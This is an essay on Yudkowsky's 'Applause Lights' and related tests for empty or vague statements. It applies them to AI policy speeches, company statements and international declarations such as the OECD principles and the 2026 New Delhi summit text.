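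Other commenters thought that an audience can learn about the speaker from such sentences. One described slogans as cues to group identification. Another argued that politicians who say something close to a tautology show that they know the jargon, are willing to use it, and are moderates who will probably keep things as they are. That can be useful to know, since a minister who talks about balancing risks and opportunities is probably not about to announce a ban on AI, even though the words don't rule one out.

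This case repeats the second numerical example, with moderation in place of a plan, and the same arithmetic shows how the sentence can become weaker evidence. It is easy to say, so speakers who want to look moderate will learn to say it. If the share of other speakers who use it rises from 30% to 80%, while moderates stay at 90%, hearing it raises a 20% estimate that the speaker is a moderate only to about 22%. A phrase can begin as useful evidence of a speaker's views and lose nearly all its value as speakers who don't hold those views adopt it.

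Vague sentences can also mislead listeners who are paying attention. The commenter who suggested checking each statement for a live alternative admitted that, on noticing that a speech was compatible with their own favourite policy, they tended to hope the politician would carry it out, with no evidence that the politician had even heard of it. Another comment cited a study from Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*, in which volunteers asked households to sign a petition to keep California beautiful, which did not say how. The commenter's explanation was that agreeing to something trivial changes how people see themselves, which makes them readier to agree to something larger later. If that is right, a sentence that contains no new information can still change what people do.

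### Cohen's negation test and an unrelated "reversal test"

The philosopher G. A. Cohen uses a similar operation in *Deeper into Bullshit* to catch the opposite fault. He was answering his fellow philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who had defined bullshit by the speaker's indifference to whether what he says is true. Cohen was more interested in a kind found in academic writing, where the defect is in the text. He calls it unclarifiable unclarity, meaning that the text is obscure and any attempt to clarify it produces something readers can't recognise as a version of the original.

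Cohen declines to define clarity, but he offers a sufficient condition for unclarity, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. A text is unclear if adding or removing a negation does not change how plausible it is, because a reader who would react the same way to a statement and its negation has not grasped what the statement claims. Cohen expects the hoax article that the physicist Alan Sokal published in the journal *Social Text* to fail this test.

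An applause light such as "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI" sounds ridiculous when negated, because everyone understands the original and already accepts it. It therefore easily passes Cohen's test for bullshit, which a sentence fails if its negation sounds just as good because nobody understands either version. A sentence worth saying usually has an opposite that listeners can tell apart from it and that some of them might believe.

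Cohen is more careful than Yudkowsky about what his test can establish. He says that it will miss some unclarifiable texts and that it does not apply to other kinds of bullshit, such as grossly bad arguments or claims that nobody could ever check. He also distinguishes an unclear sentence from an unclear reason for saying it. His example of the second is Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand him. The sentence is plain enough, but a reader may wonder what its point is. Applause lights resemble this second case, because the audience knows what "balancing risks and opportunities" means but not why they are being told about it.

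Cohen's definition of bullshit concerns the text, so he can allow that an honest lover of truth may utter it without realising. The same allowance would improve Yudkowsky's term, since a critic could then call a sentence an applause light without accusing the speaker of seeking applause.

The name "reversal test" more often refers to a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for how things already are. Bostrom and Ord proposed it in *The Reversal Test* (*Ethics*, 2006), a year before Yudkowsky's essay. Their main subject was the enhancement of human abilities such as intelligence. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. A person who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present level happens to be best.

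The Less Wrong entry *reversal test* applies this to people who oppose longer human lifespans. They should either accept that shorter lives would be desirable or give strong reasons why the current lifespan is optimal. The burden of proof is on them because a quantity that could take many values is unlikely to be at one of the few best ones by chance. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that defenders of the status quo can often meet this challenge.

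Bostrom and Ord reverse a change in the world to examine a person's preferences, whereas Yudkowsky reverses a sentence to examine what information it gives an audience. A preference can therefore fail Bostrom and Ord's test even though the sentence expressing it passes Yudkowsky's. For example, many people dispute the claim "We should not extend human lifespans", so it is not an applause light, even if the person making it has no good reason to think the present lifespan is ideal. Another Less Wrong post, *reversal tests in argument and debate*, uses the name for a third test, which checks whether one would accept the same reasoning if it supported the other side. A commenter there objected that Bostrom and Ord had meant something else by the term.

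## The mock speech and real AI declarations

*Applause Lights* ends with a talk that Yudkowsky was tempted to give, nine sentences about advanced AI made only of applause lights. The speaker wants to balance the risks and opportunities and avoid unnecessary dangers. People should plan wisely, avoid both panic and blind enthusiasm, and respect everyone with a stake in the Singularity. They should also try to benefit as many individuals as possible, avoid violent conflict, keep massive destructive power out of the hands of individuals, and think about these issues before it is too late.

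One commenter reversed the whole speech to make the speaker urge the audience to welcome the risks and "plan stupidly and irrationally". Nobody gives that speech seriously, but some of the original sentences do better than others if the test is whether somebody in the debate holds the opposite view.

"We should not needlessly confront entirely unnecessary dangers" is the emptiest line in the mock speech. Nobody can defend the opposite, because "needlessly" and "unnecessary" already imply that the dangers should be avoided. People disagree about which dangers are necessary. A developer racing to build powerful AI before a less careful rival could say the line sincerely, and so could MIRI, which wants to stop the race.

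The sentence about spreading the benefits does slightly better on the reversal test, because many politicians put their own citizens first rather than trying to help as many individuals as possible. But hardly anyone argues for restricting the benefits to a few people.

The sentence about keeping massive destructive capability away from individuals has the most content. Its reversal sounds mad, but the original sentence, taken seriously, could justify banning the free release of very capable AI models. Many people oppose such a ban, which would rule out Cascio's open-source proposal. The sentence is also in tension with the one about benefits, since wide access to a powerful system can spread both its benefits and its dangers.

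"We should think through these issues before, not after, it is too late" resembles the sentence about unnecessary dangers, because "too late" already implies that waiting would be a mistake. People do disagree, though, about whether releasing less powerful systems first is good preparation. OpenAI argued in its 2023 statement "Planning for AGI and beyond" that developers have to learn this way. Some critics reply that it won't prepare anyone for problems that allow only one attempt.

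Michael Vassar objected in the comments that the speech was not empty. He read it as endorsing reasonable general policies that people mostly fail to follow. He may well be right that people fail to follow them, but people who plan badly seldom think they do, and a general call to plan wisely doesn't tell them what to change.

### Would the audience laugh?

Yudkowsky wondered how long an audience would take to start laughing at the mock speech. Robin Hanson predicted in the comments that most audiences never would, and someone replied that the speaker would still get plenty of applause. One reader had tried such a speech as a school valedictorian and gave up after about 15 seconds because of the laughter, but another imagined a favourite politician delivering Yudkowsky's version and was embarrassed to be nodding along with real enthusiasm.

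Research on political speeches gives Hanson some support. Heritage and Greatbatch (1986), in *Generating applause*, studied 476 speeches from the 1981 British party conferences and found that seven rhetorical formats accompanied nearly 70% of the applause. These include the contrast, in which the speaker sets two things against each other, and the list, usually of three items. *“Stirring it up!” Emotionality in audience responses to political speeches* recounts that Heritage and Greatbatch added five devices to those described in earlier research, including the puzzle and solution, in which the speaker raises a question and then answers it. These formats help an audience anticipate the end of a point, so that people can start clapping together.

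The pattern held broadly across parties, regardless of the speaker's political status or the message's popularity. Delivery also mattered a great deal. At least four of the nine sentences in the mock speech contain contrasts, including "before, not after" and "as many individuals as possible, rather than being restricted to a few". A practised speaker could probably get applause for them.

However, the same finding makes applause poor evidence that a sentence is empty. If the format matters this much, a detailed and controversial proposal should also get applause when the speaker phrases it as a contrast. Sentence structure may act as the studio sign in Yudkowsky's metaphor as much as words like "democracy" do.

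The 70% is a share of the applause, so it doesn't show how often the formats failed to produce any. Party conferences are full of supporters who come prepared to clap. A later comparison of 14 speeches by Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn linked 98% of collective applause to eleven devices, but a longer list of devices will account for more of it. The review *Claps and Claptrap* also covers speech content and uninvited applause, so technique is not the whole explanation. Counting applause also can't show whether listeners learned anything.

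### A politician who came close to the reversal

In 2007 it was hard to find anyone who would say that we shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI. JD Vance, the US vice-president, came close to saying so at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that conferences on new technology were often too risk averse and that AI called for "precisely the opposite". Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

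Vance still weighed costs and benefits, though he came down heavily against restricting AI. He argued that restrictions would favour established companies and paralyse a promising technology. Near the end he said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window, but focus matters". He compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse.

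So Vance could have opened with "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI" and then given the same speech. A delegate who heard only that sentence could not have told whether the speaker wanted more regulation or less, which is a stronger reason to distrust it than the fact that its reversal sounds odd.

Vance used some applause lights too. By itself, his warning against "excessive regulation" would be one, since nobody favours too much regulation. But he named the European Union's Digital Services Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, as examples, so by Yudkowsky's rule the warning was more than an applause light.

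### Using the essay against AI policy language

Altman shared a draft of "Planning for AGI and beyond" with a reviewer who thought OpenAI was on track to get everyone killed. In March 2023 the reviewer published line-by-line comments that linked to *Applause Lights* and called two of OpenAI's sentences applause lights.

One was OpenAI's wish for AGI to be "an amplifier of humanity". The reviewer accepted some charitable readings of the phrase but doubted that increasing everyone's power at once would lead to a good future, and compared it to raising a child by spoiling them. The other called for great scrutiny of all efforts to build AGI and public consultation on major decisions. The reviewer agreed that nobody should secretly try to control the world, but was willing to see people develop defensive technology in secret, and thought a more detailed proposal might remove the worry.

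In both cases the reviewer feared that the sentence was false on some readings. Yudkowsky objected to the line about balancing risks and opportunities for a different reason, which was that everyone already agrees with it. A phrase like "amplifier of humanity" can win approval because each listener gives it a different meaning, and some of those meanings have serious opponents. The reversal test would not reveal this problem, because the reversal sounds bad until somebody explains what the original means.

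OpenAI also wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it, and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". The reviewer fully endorsed sharing the benefits, but thought that sharing access and governance widely in the short term would be reckless, and compared equal access to early AGI with "a nuclear bomb in every household". The reviewer did not call OpenAI's sentence an applause light, but it joins a popular claim to two disputed ones, and someone who approves of the whole may have thought only about the benefits.

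The closest match to the mock speech was OpenAI's statement that the balance between the upsides and downsides of releasing its systems could shift at some point, in which case it would significantly change its plans. The reviewer found this too vague to understand and asked for more detail. OpenAI had named some downsides, such as helping malicious actors and accelerating an unsafe race, but it gave no threshold at which they would outweigh the upsides.

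The blogger Scott Alexander raised a related worry in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He imagined ExxonMobil issuing an excellent statement on climate change, with firm commitments that would apply once climate change became "a real threat". An environmentalist might feel heard, but if ExxonMobil decides when the threat has become real, it can put off even a very precise commitment indefinitely.

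*Model UN solutions*, a Less Wrong post of December 2023, builds on Yudkowsky's essay. It is named after the school exercise in which students play national delegates and draft resolutions. Its examples concern climate change but apply easily to AI. The post distinguishes applause lights from proposals too vague to specify any change, such as setting up task forces to find the best approaches, and from proposals that ignore their costs, such as funding a new education programme. Besides asking whether anyone holds the opposite view, it recommends asking how a proposal differs from the status quo and who would lose out.

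Those two extra questions can reveal gaps in proposals that pass the reversal test. Many people would oppose a new AI agency, for example, so a call for one passes. The listener still needs to know what the agency could do that existing regulators can't, and whose budget would fund it.

A commenter suggested comparing the students' efforts with real United Nations resolutions and quoted Security Council Resolution 2712, on the war in Gaza. The Council's call for the immediate release of all hostages is specific, but its call for humanitarian pauses lasting "a sufficient number of days" is vague. The Council also asked the Secretary-General to report on progress at its next meeting on the subject. Diplomats evidently mix precise and vague wording in one text, so a reader has to test each clause separately.

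### Principles that hide conflicts

In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental guidelines on AI. According to the OECD (2019), its 36 members and six other countries agreed to standards meant to make AI systems "robust, safe, fair and trustworthy". Eight days later, a commenter on a Less Wrong post about the OECD's agenda linked to Yudkowsky's essay.

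Nobody campaigns for fragile, dangerous, unfair and untrustworthy AI, so the phrase fails the reversal test. A more serious problem is that the qualities can conflict. Suppose a bank's most accurate model for predicting who will repay a loan rejects applicants from one ethnic group far more often than others. Adjusting the model to even out the rejections may make it less accurate. A banker who wants accurate predictions and a campaigner who wants equal treatment can both support "robust and fair" AI without agreeing on whether to adjust the model.

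Jess Whittlestone and colleagues made this complaint in a 2019 paper, arguing that AI ethics principles are too general to guide action and conceal conflicts between values. They wanted researchers and policymakers to state these conflicts openly, such as the one between using personal data to improve public services and respecting people's privacy. This is the mechanism question of how to settle conflicts, applied to values instead of interest groups.

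Also in 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 AI ethics documents and found the same pattern on a larger scale. More than half of the documents mentioned transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but they differed substantially on what these principles meant and how to put them into practice. Prothro and Grigg had found the same gap between principles and cases among voters.

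### The New Delhi Declaration

The latest summit declaration came out of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, had adopted the nonbinding text. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU.

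The preamble, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), includes the claim that AI's promise is "best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". This is very close to the mock speech. The claim has some content, since a person could hold that AI's promise lies mainly in faster science, however widely people share the results, but nobody would say so at a summit.

The sentence means a little more in context. According to Fortune, many people hoped the summit would help middle powers prevent a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of the benefits. An Indian or Brazilian delegate who says "shared by humanity" may be complaining about those companies. But the American and Chinese governments endorsed the same words, presumably because they thought the words didn't require their companies to give anything up.

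The preamble also states that today's choices will shape the AI-enabled world that future generations inherit. The fatalistic Singularity enthusiasts whom Cascio criticised believed the opposite, so the sentence would be a real challenge to them. But governments rarely sign declarations stating that their decisions make no difference.

The most informative of the three sentences calls robust digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity "prerequisites for deploying AI", as quoted in New Kerala's *88 Nations Unite* (2026). An engineer could dispute this by pointing to small models that run on a phone without an internet connection. If the sentence is true, poor countries need cables and power stations before they need chatbots, which is useful for donors to know. But it doesn't identify who should pay, so it leaves open the question from *Model UN solutions* about who loses out.

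The American endorsement is informative because the United States, along with Britain, had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. That text was also nonbinding and full of agreeable phrases, but the refusals were unusual enough to make news.

### A pledge specific enough to drop

By contrast, the AI company Anthropic committed in its 2023 safety policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

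The original pledge easily passes the reversal test. Many people think a careful company should keep going even when its safety measures lag, because stopping alone would only give the lead to less careful rivals. The pledge also had a condition and a consequence, so outsiders could tell when Anthropic abandoned it.

No one could show that a government had abandoned the view that humanity should share the benefits of AI. It would also be impossible to show that OpenAI had broken Altman's principle that society should make the key decisions about AI, because he doesn't define "key".

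Anthropic's pledge was specific but not reliable. Someone who counted on it in 2023 turned out to be wrong, and might have been better off with a vaguer statement that raised no expectations. Yudkowsky's tools measure how much information a sentence gives an audience, not whether the speaker will keep a promise. A listener has to judge that from the speaker's incentives and record.

### The case for agreed vagueness

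Diplomats have good reason to write sentences that nobody would reverse, because everyone can sign them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people settle on something without agreeing on the reasons for it. Two judges may agree that a plaintiff should win while holding incompatible theories of law. People drafting a constitution may agree to protect free speech and leave its limits for later.

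Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They urged researchers worried about AI's present harms to work with those worried about its long-term dangers on policies that both groups could support for their own reasons.

This defense fits some vague texts better than others. Sunstein's judges decide the case but leave the theory open, and Stix and Maas wanted cooperation on actual policies. The signatories in New Delhi did roughly the reverse, agreeing on a general aim and leaving the policies open. Their declaration is more like the constitution, but the constitution's general clauses become useful because courts later apply them to particular disputes, and no court does this for summit declarations.

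A vaguely worded statement can still matter because of who signs it. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for research on how to reap AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Nisan, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, found it amusing that a letter marking a major milestone for AI safety so closely resembled the mock speech.

The resemblance is real, but the letter differs in two ways. First, its signers included leading AI researchers at a time when many in the field thought such concerns premature. Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Readers therefore learned something from the names that they could not learn from the text. Second, specifics followed, so the letter was not an applause light under Yudkowsky's own condition. It came with a list of research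 priorities, and within months the institute was funding 37 research projects, mainly with money from Elon Musk.

The OECD makes a similar claim about government texts. When it announced its AI principles, it argued that its earlier nonbinding principles had helped governments design national laws, and gave its privacy guidelines as an example. The OECD has an interest in saying so, and governments already planning a law may be the most willing to sign principles first. The EU's AI Act gives the claim some support, since its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. The nonbinding text supplied wording for a binding one, though the EU might have passed much the same law without it.

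Others can also take a declaration more seriously than its signatories intended. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, a nonbinding agreement that included general promises to respect human rights. The next year, dissidents in Moscow set up a group to document violations, and activists in Czechoslovakia cited the agreement against their own government. The Final Act also provided for a follow-up meeting, which opened in Belgrade in 1977. Western diplomats could question the Soviet record there in front of the other signatories.
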